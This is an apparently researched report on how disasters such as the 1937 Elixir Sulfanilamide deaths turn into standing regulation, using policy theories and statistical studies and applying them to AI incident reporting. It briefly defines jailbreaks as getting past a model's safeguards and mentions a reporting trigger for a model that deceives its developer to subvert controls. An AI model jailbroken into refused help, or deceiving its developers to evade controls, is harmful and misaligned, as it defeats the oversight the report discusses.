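# How single safety incidents lead to permanent regulation, and what this means for AI labs

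## What counts as an incident, a standing regime and escalation

Much of the safety law in aviation, medicine and finance dates from a particular disaster. After a crash, a poisoning or a bank failure, a government creates an agency, a licence or a duty to report that lasts long after the public has forgotten what prompted it. Most accidents lead to nothing of the kind. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of American drug law, says scholars commonly trace new regulatory statutes to crises, tragedies or scandals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similarly observed that, more than once, Congress has sent a president a public health bill only after a medical disaster.

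The pattern matters to AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI, because the laws on their products are new and incidents have begun to accumulate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help its maker trained it to refuse. A lab that learns of a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell and when, and that decision may affect whether the incident ends with a software fix or a new law.

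### Incidents and near misses

An incident is a discrete event in which a technology caused harm, or plainly could have. An incident that caused no harm is a near miss.

The definition of an incident should include near misses because the amount of harm is a poor guide to the policy response. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) collects cases from several industries. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did harm too small to measure, yet it reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way. Extreme weather of the kind climate change makes more likely can be catastrophic for the places it strikes, but its effect on climate policy is unclear. AI Impacts based some entries on limited reading, so they illustrate the point but don't prove it.

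Writers on AI risk also use the terms "warning shot", "fire alarm" and "trigger event", often loosely. In the definitions that AI Impacts gathered, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones, and a fire alarm creates common knowledge that the time to act has come. Such terms define an event partly by the reaction to it, so they are little use for asking why some events provoke no reaction. "Incident" is the better word here because it doesn't assume one.

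Legal definitions tend to be narrower. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, and found that most triggers for compulsory reporting require harm to have already happened. Under SB 53, as they read it, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or property damage. They found one clear exception in that law, for a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls. A lab could therefore have a serious near miss and no duty to report it.

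The word "discrete" also excludes harms that build up across large populations without any moment of onset, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Gomez and colleagues criticise existing reporting rules for missing these harms. A slow harm becomes an incident only when a particular case, such as a death, draws attention to it.

### What makes a regime a standing one

A standing regime is lasting oversight, based in law or contract, by a responsible body with powers such as licensing, inspection or compulsory reporting. A practical test is whether anyone has the power to examine a new product from a company that has not yet hurt anybody.

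Several common responses to an incident fail that test. An emergency order can take a dangerous product off the market within days, but it addresses one danger and normally ends with it. This limit is relevant to the June 2026 order over the AI model Fable 5. Fines punish particular firms for what they have already done. A lawsuit may compensate the injured and frighten other firms into taking more care, but it gives no official continuing power over them. A bill that dies in committee does not change the law, although the draft may be useful later.

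### The steps of escalation

In this report, escalation is the sequence by which one incident leads to a standing regime. Gomez and colleagues use the word for passing an incident to a higher level of authority, up to international coordination, which is closer to a single early step in the sequence below.

1. The event takes place.
2. The public and policymakers learn of it. When they do so suddenly and at about the same time, the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls it a focusing event.
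3. An inquiry assigns cause and blame.
4. Officials or critics discover a gap in legal authority: nobody had the power to prevent the event, or to respond to it properly.
5. Someone puts forward a proposal to close the gap.
6. A legislature or another body with the power to do so adopts the proposal, often during a short opportunity that John Kingdon, another political scientist, called a policy window.
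7. The arrangement survives once attention fades.

The process can stop at any step, and the steps do not always happen in this order. Proposals, for example, are often older than the incident that gets them passed into law. An American case from 1937 went through all seven steps, and its records are good enough to show which steps the deaths affected.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections, sold as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid form. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance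 and fragrance. The company did not test it on animals or look up the published studies that linked the solvent to kidney damage, and the law required neither. In September the company sent out 633 shipments of the mixture.

The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. That December, *Medicine: Post-Mortem* in *Time* reported 73 deaths that the FDA attributed directly to the drug and another 20 in doubt. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a talk on the law that followed, puts the total at 107. About six gallons caused these deaths. The company had distributed 240 gallons, enough to kill over 4,000 people by an estimate Junod cites, so the elixir was both a disaster and a much larger near miss.

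Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the association's laboratory identified the solvent and put out warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard on 14 October from a physician in New York. By then, Ballentine writes, the company had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without telling them that it could kill. It sent a stronger message only when the FDA insisted. Some doctors also hid what they knew. One in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and none had died, when four of his patients had. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered almost all of the elixir that patients had not already drunk.

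Both houses of Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, for a report. *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) describes how the Secretary presented the deaths as an avoidable tragedy that called for a change in the law. The report included a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt from Maisie Nidiffer, whose six-year-old daughter Joan had died, and a photograph of Joan that many newspapers had also printed.

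Samuel Massengill, the firm's owner, denied any responsibility and suggested to customers that sulfanilamide itself had caused the harm. Pathologists working for the FDA found that the solvent was responsible. If the drug had been at fault, the lesson would have been about how doctors prescribed a valuable new medicine. But a few simple animal tests would have revealed the solvent's danger, and a legislature could require such tests. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, therefore turned attention from the company to the statute, complaining that his agency had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

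Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could lawfully sell a poisonous, untested medicine. But the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's product contained none, so the government made 25 seizures on the ground that the label was false. If the company had called the product a "solution", Ballentine notes, the FDA would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery. The company eventually paid a fine of about $26,000, the largest ever under the 1906 law, and by December 1937 it was settling damage suits for $2,000 at most. The government still had no way to stop the next untested drug before it reached a pharmacy.

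### The bill that was already there

Officials had been trying to replace the 1906 Act for more than four years. The fullest account is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill and admits to being "a biased judge" of it. Cavers writes that Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced that bill on 12 June 1933 without having read all of it. Makers of proprietary medicines fought it, publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and apple-growers feared strict limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit. In June 1936 the House of Representatives rejected one version by 190 votes to 70 in a dispute over which agency should police advertising. A new version passed the Senate in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when people began to die.

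Cavers thought the disaster might well have happened even if one of the earlier bills had been law. Those bills would have let the FDA seize a drug for being dangerous, but only once it was on sale. The idea of examining drugs before sale entered the legislation only after the deaths. Copeland introduced a bill to that effect in the autumn of 1937, Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller one, and a House committee added a slightly changed version of Chapman's text to the main bill. The Senate passed Copeland's separate bill in May 1938 without debate.

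Everything else in the main bill remained open to bargaining. In March 1938, with the deaths still recent, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as the medicine makers wanted. The apple-growers won a clause allowing district courts to block the Department of Agriculture's regulations, and the Secretary of Agriculture wrote that he would rather keep the old law than accept the clause. The House passed it anyway, and negotiators from the two chambers later softened it. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938.

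The FDA, in *Part II* of its legal history, says public outcry over the poisonings reshaped the drug provisions and propelled the whole bill through Congress. Junod also credits horror at the deaths with pushing the bill through, but adds that final passage did not come easily. Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass, and he found hardly any public interest in the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about its progress. These accounts are compatible if people paid attention to the deaths but very little to the legislation. The evidence that the elixir produced the new-drug clause is strong, since the clause came after the deaths and responded to them directly. The elixir probably hastened the rest of the Act too, but nobody can tell from the record whether the Act would have failed without it.

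### What the 1938 Act created

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) forbade anyone to ship a new drug across state lines without an effective application to the Secretary of Agriculture. The applicant had to supply the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label, along with full reports of the safety investigations. The Secretary had to refuse if the tests were inadequate, if they failed to show that the drug was safe, or if there was too little information to decide. This put the burden of proof on the maker, whereas under the old law the government had to find a fault in a product already on sale.

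A company could start selling a new drug on the sixtieth day after filing its application unless the Secretary intervened, so the FDA's history is slightly generous in calling this "pre-market approval". The Secretary could postpone that date to no later than the 180th day after filing, and could suspend an application later if experience showed the drug to be unsafe. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 Act were exempt from the new-drug clause as long as their labels made the same claims about use. Inspectors gained authority to enter factories with the owner's permission, and Congress made it an offence to refuse. The new-drug clause took effect on the day the Act was signed, and most of the Act took effect a year later.

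This was a standing regime, with a statute, a responsible department, and powers that applied to companies with clean records. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, it changed the FDA from a policing agency concerned with confiscating bad drugs to one increasingly occupied with evaluating new ones. Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects abroad, and in 1981 Ballentine still called the 1938 Act the basis of FDA regulation.

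### Five questions for comparing cases

The elixir was not the only medicine killing Americans in the 1930s. Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness for years, and that cinchophen, a common remedy for painful conditions, had destroyed people's livers. Neither had moved Congress to act. A single success can therefore mislead, and cases from different industries need the same questions put to them:

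1. What authority was missing? If existing law already allowed officials to prevent the event, the case for a new regime is weaker, and the failure may lie in enforcement.
2. Was a proposal ready? It matters whether the draft already contained the remedy or, as in 1937, supplied only a vehicle for one.
3. Whom did people blame? Blame that stops at one careless firm can end in a fine, while blame that reaches the law itself gives legislators something to change.
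4. What did the response create? The answer should name the responsible body and its continuing powers.
5. Did it last? Only the years after attention has faded can show this, so for recent AI incidents the answer has to remain provisional.

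## Theories of why one event can change the law

Political scientists, lawyers and economists have several explanations for why some deaths, like those from the elixir, change the law and others, like those from dinitrophenol, do not. Some explain how an event catches attention, some how attention becomes a statute, and some what remains of the new powers years later. Where the explanations overlap, they disagree about how much the scale of the harm matters, whether new powers last, and whether laws passed in a hurry are worse than others.

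### Ready proposals

The usual starting point is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes policymaking as three largely separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often for years with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. Now and then an advocate has a chance to join the three. This is the policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call an "often fleeting opportunity". Statistics and reports on existing programmes can draw attention to a problem, but *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that they often lack the force of a disaster.

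If Kingdon is right, an event that happens when nobody has a workable proposal should not lead to a new regulatory regime, because attention will move on before anyone can draft one. The elixir case only partly fits, because the main bill was ready but the new-drug clause was not. An existing bill can apparently be enough if the missing part is simple to draft. If any old proposal counts as preparation, the theory is almost impossible to refute, since most fields have many old proposals.

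Kingdon was mainly explaining which subjects officials come to take seriously. Adoption is a later step, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines it as the formal choice of one idea among competitors. American school shootings often reach the agenda without leading to the adoption of a policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to rival groups filling a bitterly divided debate with their own versions of the problem. They also cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, which opened instead after experience had built up over several events. The "single incident" behind a law may often be the latest in a series, and the one that people remember.

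### Organised groups and the size of the harm

Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was broad enough to include a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) narrowed the definition so that researchers could count cases. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, so near misses can qualify. The harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract.

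Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Reda's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, an earthquake and a hurricane can do equal damage, but scientists do far more work on earthquakes before they happen, which creates stronger pressure for preventive measures. Birkland found "no discernible advocacy coalition" around hurricanes, and Congress mostly funded clean-up and relief. Birkland also found that events affecting more people do not put more pressure on elected officials.

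This predicts that, of two equally damaging disasters, the one in a field with organised experts should lead to more preventive law. A series of hurricanes that produced strict national building rules without a coalition of experts would count against it. Organised groups can also work against change. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event, groups often try either to expand an issue or to contain it. Public anger over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The Three Mile Island accident, whose effects nobody could see, had less concrete results in a field that was already polarised.

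Scholars within this school disagree somewhat about severity. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, list it among the conditions that can make an event more influential, along with suddenness, framing and the institutions already in the field. COVID-19, the case they studied, had killed more than two million people when they wrote, and it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. Yet they concluded that it lacked the features of a focusing event and had not yet produced lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards, though 2021 was early to judge. Severity probably helps an event get noticed, while preparation has more influence on what officials do next. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland likewise treats media attention and wide public concern as necessary for new policy, along with advocacy groups and existing policy ideas.

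In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on a subject can stay the same for decades and then change quickly. They argued that a small circle of agencies, companies and legislative committees often controls a subject and maintains a favourable public image of it, an arrangement they called a policy monopoly. While the monopoly holds, complaints meet resistance and die out. But if critics spread a less flattering image and take their case to courts, state governments or rival committees, each success attracts more critics, and change speeds up. American nuclear power was one of their main cases. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, its public image had worsened and opponents had found new places to challenge it, so the policy monopoly was already collapsing.

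On this account, an incident matters most where control is already weakening. The theory would be wrong if policy changed smoothly in proportion to the problems it addressed. In later work on the US federal budget, Jones and Baumgartner found many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would contain. This supports the general pattern, but it doesn't help anyone predict which incident will cause the next jump. Researchers in this tradition also count court rulings and other political developments as shocks, which makes it easy to find a suitable shock after a policy has changed.

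### How alarm spreads and who explains it

People judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of an example. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit becomes more powerful when people also influence one another. Some people adopt a fear because others seem to hold it, while some who doubt it stay quiet or voice it anyway to avoid disapproval. In the resulting "availability cascade", each statement of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable to the next person. Activists, companies and officials can start a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who try "availability entrepreneurs".

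Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste and a neighbourhood had later grown up around the site. In June 1978 local newspaper stories alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who began going door to door. By early August the state health commissioner, and then President Jimmy Carter, had declared an emergency. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion of spending on hazardous waste over five years. Kuran and Sunstein cite later studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents. They also report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before the publicity began, so the case also supports Kingdon's theory.

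A cascade differs from a focusing event in that, under Kuran and Sunstein's theory, people must become afraid by reacting to one another. If millions of people hear of a crash at the same moment and each becomes afraid independently, that is not a cascade. The theory implies that the same facts can lead to opposite outcomes depending on the first reports. It would be weakened if public alarm closely matched the measured danger, or if people expressed the same fears in anonymous polls as they did in front of their neighbours.

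Psychological experiments partly support the theory. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports that people were willing to pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk varied tenfold. This is evidence that a frightening description can lead people to disregard how likely the harm is, but not that fear spreads from person to person.

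Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell put more weight on deliberate argument. In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009) they describe how rival camps dispute how serious an event was, what caused it and who should answer for it. Defenders of existing policy call it bad luck or one person's misconduct, while their opponents present it as proof that the policy has failed. Office-holders are also trying to save their careers, and an official inquiry can decide which version prevails. The 1937 dispute over whether the drug, the solvent or the statute was at fault fits this theory well.

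The theory implies that the law will change little when people accept chance or a lone culprit as the explanation. A major new regulatory regime that followed such an explanation would be evidence against the theory. DeLeo and colleagues give one reason to expect exceptions. They list claims that an event was unforeseeable among the factors that make it more influential, because such claims let the officials responsible for the problem blame the harm on chance. Officials who do not have to defend their own record may find it easier to support reform.

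### Whether the new powers last

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) makes the best-known argument that public concern fades. In its issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public does. A crisis then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a solution, people discover what the solution would cost, and interest declines. The issue ends in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted in Cahn). The cycle would not hold as a general rule if concern stayed high for many years after the costs were clear. Hazardous waste comes close to such a case. The EPA found in 1987 that Americans still ranked waste sites first among environmental problems, nine years after the alarm at Love Canal and well into an expensive clean-up programme.

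New government powers can outlast the public attention that led to them. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that Downs left it unclear whether governments act before interest declines. If they do, they will already have created agencies and programmes, which don't dissolve by themselves. Downs also expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than those still undiscovered. The common contrast, in which Downs saw only passing interest and Birkland saw lasting change, is therefore overdrawn.

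Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and mid-1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes. In the areas they compared, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it.

That average looks fragile given their own counts. They left housing out of the comparison, although it peaked in the 1940s. Housing had 16 changes in 1933–39 and about 16 per decade after its peak. Transport rose only from about 20 changes per decade to 22, and the final "decade" lasted twelve and a half years. The increases in defence and welfare were much larger. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that an organisation can move within the government without changing what it does.

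The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that citizens want fast action during a crisis and accept less debate, which gives officials unusual freedom. Governments then take new authority over the economy instead of just spending more. Conscription, for example, hides part of the cost of an army because the government pays conscripts less than it would need to offer volunteers. After the crisis, the government gives up much of its new authority but keeps some of it, a pattern Higgs called the ratchet. Agencies and legal precedents survive, and people who have lived under the wider powers accept them more easily in the next crisis.

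Testing the ratchet means comparing the government's powers after a crisis with the level they would have reached if the earlier trend had continued. If the two eventually met, the crisis would have had no permanent effect and Higgs would be wrong, but nobody can observe the path without the crisis. Sweden avoided fighting in both world wars and still built a large state, which looks like a counterexample. In comments on Econlib (2014), one reader replied that the effects of those crises are visible in Swedish data anyway, and another noted that Britain and the United States had taken important steps towards bigger government just before 1914. Higgs was writing about world wars and the Great Depression, and this evidence does not settle whether a ratchet also follows a single accident.

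In Kuran and Sunstein's account, a policy can become permanent or be suddenly reversed. It can outlive the evidence for it because each doubter risks unpopularity by speaking up and has little chance of changing anything alone. Because doubters stay silent, agreement on the policy may be shallow, and a small shock that brings their doubts into the open can undo it.

### Whether hurried law is worse law

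Kuran and Sunstein believe that fast cascades push governments into expensive measures before anyone has checked the facts. Their example is TWA Flight 800, an airliner that crashed in 1996 with no survivors among the 230 people it was carrying. Rumours of a bomb or missile spread, and a White House commission proposed extensive protections against terrorism 45 days after its creation. President Bill Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. In 2000 investigators concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimated total cost of more than $6 billion for the measures, and argue that slower and more expensive air travel may have caused deaths by leading people to drive instead.

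Kuran and Sunstein also note that the cost per life saved by American safety rules ranges from about $100,000, for steering columns and space heaters, to well over $10 million, for some carcinogens. They blame cascades for part of the difference. In a footnote, they cite Lisa Heinzerling's article, which is sceptical of such figures. They accept that haste does little harm when the neglected risk is real and the remedy works.

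Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the reorganisation after the attacks of September 2001 damaged the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. Emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism took priority. Birkland says the agency's decline had begun before the attacks, so the hurried law was only partly to blame. On the other hand, Birkland's *The World Changed Today* (2004) traces much of the aviation security policy adopted after September 2001 to ideas that earlier disasters, including Flight 800, had brought forward. Measures that did not address the cause of one crash were thus ready to be proposed after a different event.

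The new-drug clause of 1938 was also hurried, and it lasted. But its drafters already knew the cause of the deaths, whereas the White House commission made its proposals before the cause of the crash was known. Speed may matter less than whether the investigation comes before the remedy. Two cases cannot establish that, and even in finance, where there are many examples, the legal scholars Roberta Romano and John Coffee disagree about laws made in response to crises. Some hurried laws are neither harmful nor useful. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many post-disaster statutes only put more money into existing programmes, so passing one is not evidence that a government has learned anything.

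### What each theory implies for a firm

Every entry in the last column of the table is an inference, because none of these theorists set out to explain what happens when a company voluntarily discloses its own failure. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell come closest, since they consider office-holders who accept or deny responsibility.

| Theory | Which incidents escalate | How fast | How lasting the result is | What follows for a firm that reveals its own failure (inference) |
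|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy window | Those that coincide with a ready proposal and a favourable political mood | Quickly, before the window closes | Kingdon's theory does not settle this | Timing matters: an admission has more effect while a bill is pending, and a firm that brings a workable remedy may influence the text |
| Focusing events | Sudden, rare events in fields with organised groups | Attention is immediate; law may take years or several events | Can be long-term | Telling officials before the public may soften the shock, since a focusing event reaches both at once |
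| Long stability, then sudden change | Those that strike a policy monopoly already losing control | Very slow, then very fast | Stable until the next upheaval | The same admission may do little in a quiet field and a great deal in one already under attack |
| Issue-attention cycle | Those that get a response before the public counts the cost | Within the burst of alarm | Interest fades; new organisations may stay | Interest in the admission will pass, but a body created in the meantime may not |
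| Availability cascades | Vivid events that people retell and campaigners promote | Weeks or months | May outlast the evidence or collapse suddenly | A clear first account may head off a false one, or may itself start the cascade |
| Ratchet | Those that people accept as emergencies | Quickly | Partly permanent | Calling the failure an emergency may invite powers that outlive it |
| Framing contests | Those that people come to blame on the system | Depends on when one account prevails | From symbolic gestures to fundamental reform | Accepting fault may confine blame to the firm, or hand critics evidence against the whole industry |

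These theories have conflicting implications for how a firm should respond to an incident. The theory of cascades implies that silence is dangerous because others will give the first account of the incident, while the issue-attention cycle implies that a firm could reasonably hope to wait for public alarm to fade.

We can't tell from these theories alone which one applies most often, because most of them began with events already known to have mattered. Kuran and Sunstein say they chose examples that illustrate their argument well, and they mention two defenders of the science behind one of them, the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. A history of successful policy windows omits well-prepared proposals that failed even after a disaster. Birkland's comparison is a partial exception because it covers whole classes of disaster, including many that changed little.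 Measuring how often incidents escalate requires counting the forgotten ones too, to guard against selection bias.

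## Statistical studies of how often incidents lead to regulation

Historians who look for a law's origins often find an incident. Statistical researchers instead start with a list of incidents and check whether new rules became more likely afterwards. Few have done this across many countries, and their results differ between corporate scandals and natural disasters.

### Two centuries of corporate scandals

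For *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) studied 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. They searched the archives of leading newspapers for scandals, gathered laws and standards on financial reporting and investor protection from official and scholarly sources, and asked local experts to check the lists. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations. Of the 4,071 country-years in the data (each is one country in one year), 29% had at least one scandal and 21% had at least one new regulation.

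The two totals rise and fall together, but that alone means little, since both grew along with economies and press coverage. Hail and colleagues therefore tested whether a country's scandals in the past three years help predict whether it will regulate this year, after accounting for whether it regulated in those three years. Economists call this a Granger causality test. The model also accounted for national income, inflation and permanent differences between countries. A positive result does not prove that scandals cause regulation, because something else, such as a change of government, could lead both to the exposure of frauds and to new laws.

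Scandals helped predict regulation, but only slightly. Hail and colleagues estimated that a country with scandals in all three preceding years was 6% more likely to regulate than a country with none. This figure is a marginal effect, so it probably means six percentage points on a base of about 21%. One year of scandal out of three would then add about two points. Past regulation was a better predictor, raising the chance of further regulation by 13% on the same measure.

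The estimate covers only scandals that caused a public outcry, which Hail and colleagues acknowledge are a small fraction of the cases that other researchers have collected for the United States and China. A little-noticed fraud is presumably even less likely to lead to a new rule.

The link is also fragile. It weakened once the model allowed for worldwide trends, and it mostly disappeared when Hail and colleagues looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules. It appeared in the period after 1945 but not in the years from 1970 to 2015 alone. Scandals may have become too common for a useful comparison, since after 1970 Britain had only six years without one and Japan had eight. The link was clear in emerging markets but could not be detected in developed economies, although it did appear in English common-law countries as a group. The link is therefore a weak basis for predicting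 what American or European legislators will do about AI.

Hail and colleagues also found that past regulation raised the chance of later scandals by 12%. Companies may have moved their misconduct into areas the new rules did not cover, governments may have failed to enforce the rules, or the rules may have backfired. A more benign explanation is that a clear rule lets officials recognise and prosecute behaviour that was previously tolerated. Before the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, many companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a normal business expense. Within 20 years, the securities regulator had brought more than 50 cases under the Act. The data cannot separate these explanations. If the benign one is right, a law requiring AI labs to report incidents will be followed by more recorded incidents, even if the labs behave no worse.

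Over the whole period, Hail and colleagues identified only 13 clear cases of deregulation. This is some support for Higgs's ratchet outside the wars and depressions he studied. But a count of formal repeals misses rules that remain in law after officials have stopped enforcing them.

### Natural disasters

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards led to better disaster policy in 85 countries. Under the Hyogo Framework, a plan coordinated by the United Nations, governments graded their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning, public education and preparedness. The researchers calculated how much each country's average grade changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared that change with the number of disasters in the earlier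 period and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured each of these against the country's own long-term average, because a storm season that is normal in one country may be extraordinary in another.

Sixty-three countries reported improvement, but the correlations between the severity of disasters and improvement were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This held for all the measures of severity and for long-term averages over 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. Chile suffered economic losses more than five times its 30-year average and reported the second-largest improvement of any country. Japan's losses were more than three times its average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, but it reported no change. Swaziland reported the largest improvement after a period in which disasters affected fewer people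 than usual.

The Japanese result also shows that the measure can miss important changes. Japan replaced its nuclear safety regulator in 2012 without changing the grade it gave its disaster policy as a whole. Nohrstedt and colleagues accept that the grades are subjective and that nobody outside verified them, though countries had little to gain by inflating them. The four-year period was also short, since some laws take longer to pass. The study is good evidence against the idea that worse disasters produce more policy change, but much weaker evidence on whether a particular disaster led to a particular law.

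Cities may respond more than national governments do. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that in countries with greater capacity to adapt, heavier economic losses led cities to do more about the type of disaster they had just experienced and to prepare more for disasters in general. More frequent disasters, however, led these cities to do less about other types of hazard.

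Blame may partly explain why scandals predict regulation and storms do not. A law can restrain the culprit in a corporate scandal, but a government can only prepare for a storm. AI incidents are closer to scandals in this respect, because a company built the system. But the contrast may also come partly from the measurements, since Hail and colleagues counted new rules while Nohrstedt and colleagues used self-assigned grades.

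### Attention and legislation by type of disaster

Averages across all hazards can hide differences between them. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland counted *New York Times* stories about hurricanes and earthquakes from January 1990 to October 2002. The totals were similar, with 376 stories about hurricanes and 345 about earthquakes. But only 13 of the hurricane stories appeared when there was no hurricane to report, while 210 of the earthquake stories appeared when there was no earthquake to report. Among stories published when there was an event to report, 16% of those about earthquakes and 4% of those about hurricanes discussed mitigation, meaning steps that reduce the damage from future disasters.

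Legislation followed a similar pattern. Birkland lists 15 selected federal laws on natural hazards between 1950 and 2004. Congress passed a law on earthquake research and mitigation in 1977, in response to earthquakes in Alaska and San Fernando, among other events. It created the equivalent programme for windstorms 27 years later, modelling it on the earthquake programme and passing it as part of that programme's renewal. This fits Birkland's theory that organised experts matter more than the amount of damage, although the comparison rests on one newspaper and a few laws. The comparison also suggests that attention is easier to get than legislation. In the 1998 article on mobilisation, Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field.

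The same list of laws shows how little a count of statutes can reveal. It includes the Federal Flood Insurance Act of 1956, whose programme never started because the House of Representatives refused to fund it, and the Stafford Act of 1988, which offered states grants for mitigation. By mid-1996 the government had spent less than 2% as much on those grants as on general disaster relief. Policies not set in statute can end quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency created Project Impact, a local mitigation scheme, in 1997, and the Bush administration ended it in 2001. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because an agency director, not Congress, had started it.

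The larger study by Hail and colleagues also doesn't show how many of the laws it counts created a standing regime. Its main model records only whether a country adopted any significant regulation in a given year. A year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the wide-ranging American law that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, therefore counts the same as a year with one new accounting standard. The researchers also include some voluntary arrangements, such as the founding of a professional body for accountants, and date each rule from its adoption, whether or not anyone enforced it.

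### Selection bias and the number of AI incidents

It matters whether a study starts from incidents or from regulations. Suppose an industry has 5,000 incidents in 50 years, 100 of which kill many people. In that time governments create ten permanent regulatory regimes, nine of them after an incident.

| Type of incident | Number | Followed by a standing regime | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many deaths | 100 | 6 | 6% |
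| All others | 4,900 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Total | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% |

Nine of the ten regimes began with an incident, but the 5,000 incidents produced fewer than two regimes per thousand. Someone who studies only the regimes may conclude that incidents usually lead to regulation. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the sample leaves out the incidents that led to no regime. The overall rate can also mislead, because in this example an incident that kills many people is about a hundred times as likely to produce a regime as one that does not.

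The 5,000 incidents in 50 years in this example average about two a week, so a law on any subject, adopted on any date, would have an incident shortly before it. To show that incidents influenced lawmaking, a researcher has to compare periods with many incidents to periods with few. Hail and colleagues could no longer make this comparison well for Britain and Japan after 1970.

The AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms from AI systems, is the nearest thing to a complete list of AI incidents. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on its home page was 1828. Incidents are numbered in sequence, so this is a reasonable guide to the database's size, though not an official total.

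The entries are not a random sample. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026, Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents in those three months and warns against using clusters of entries to measure how often harm occurs. Kosovo, for example, has many entries because Atherton searched its local press for older cases. Some of the added incidents happened years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

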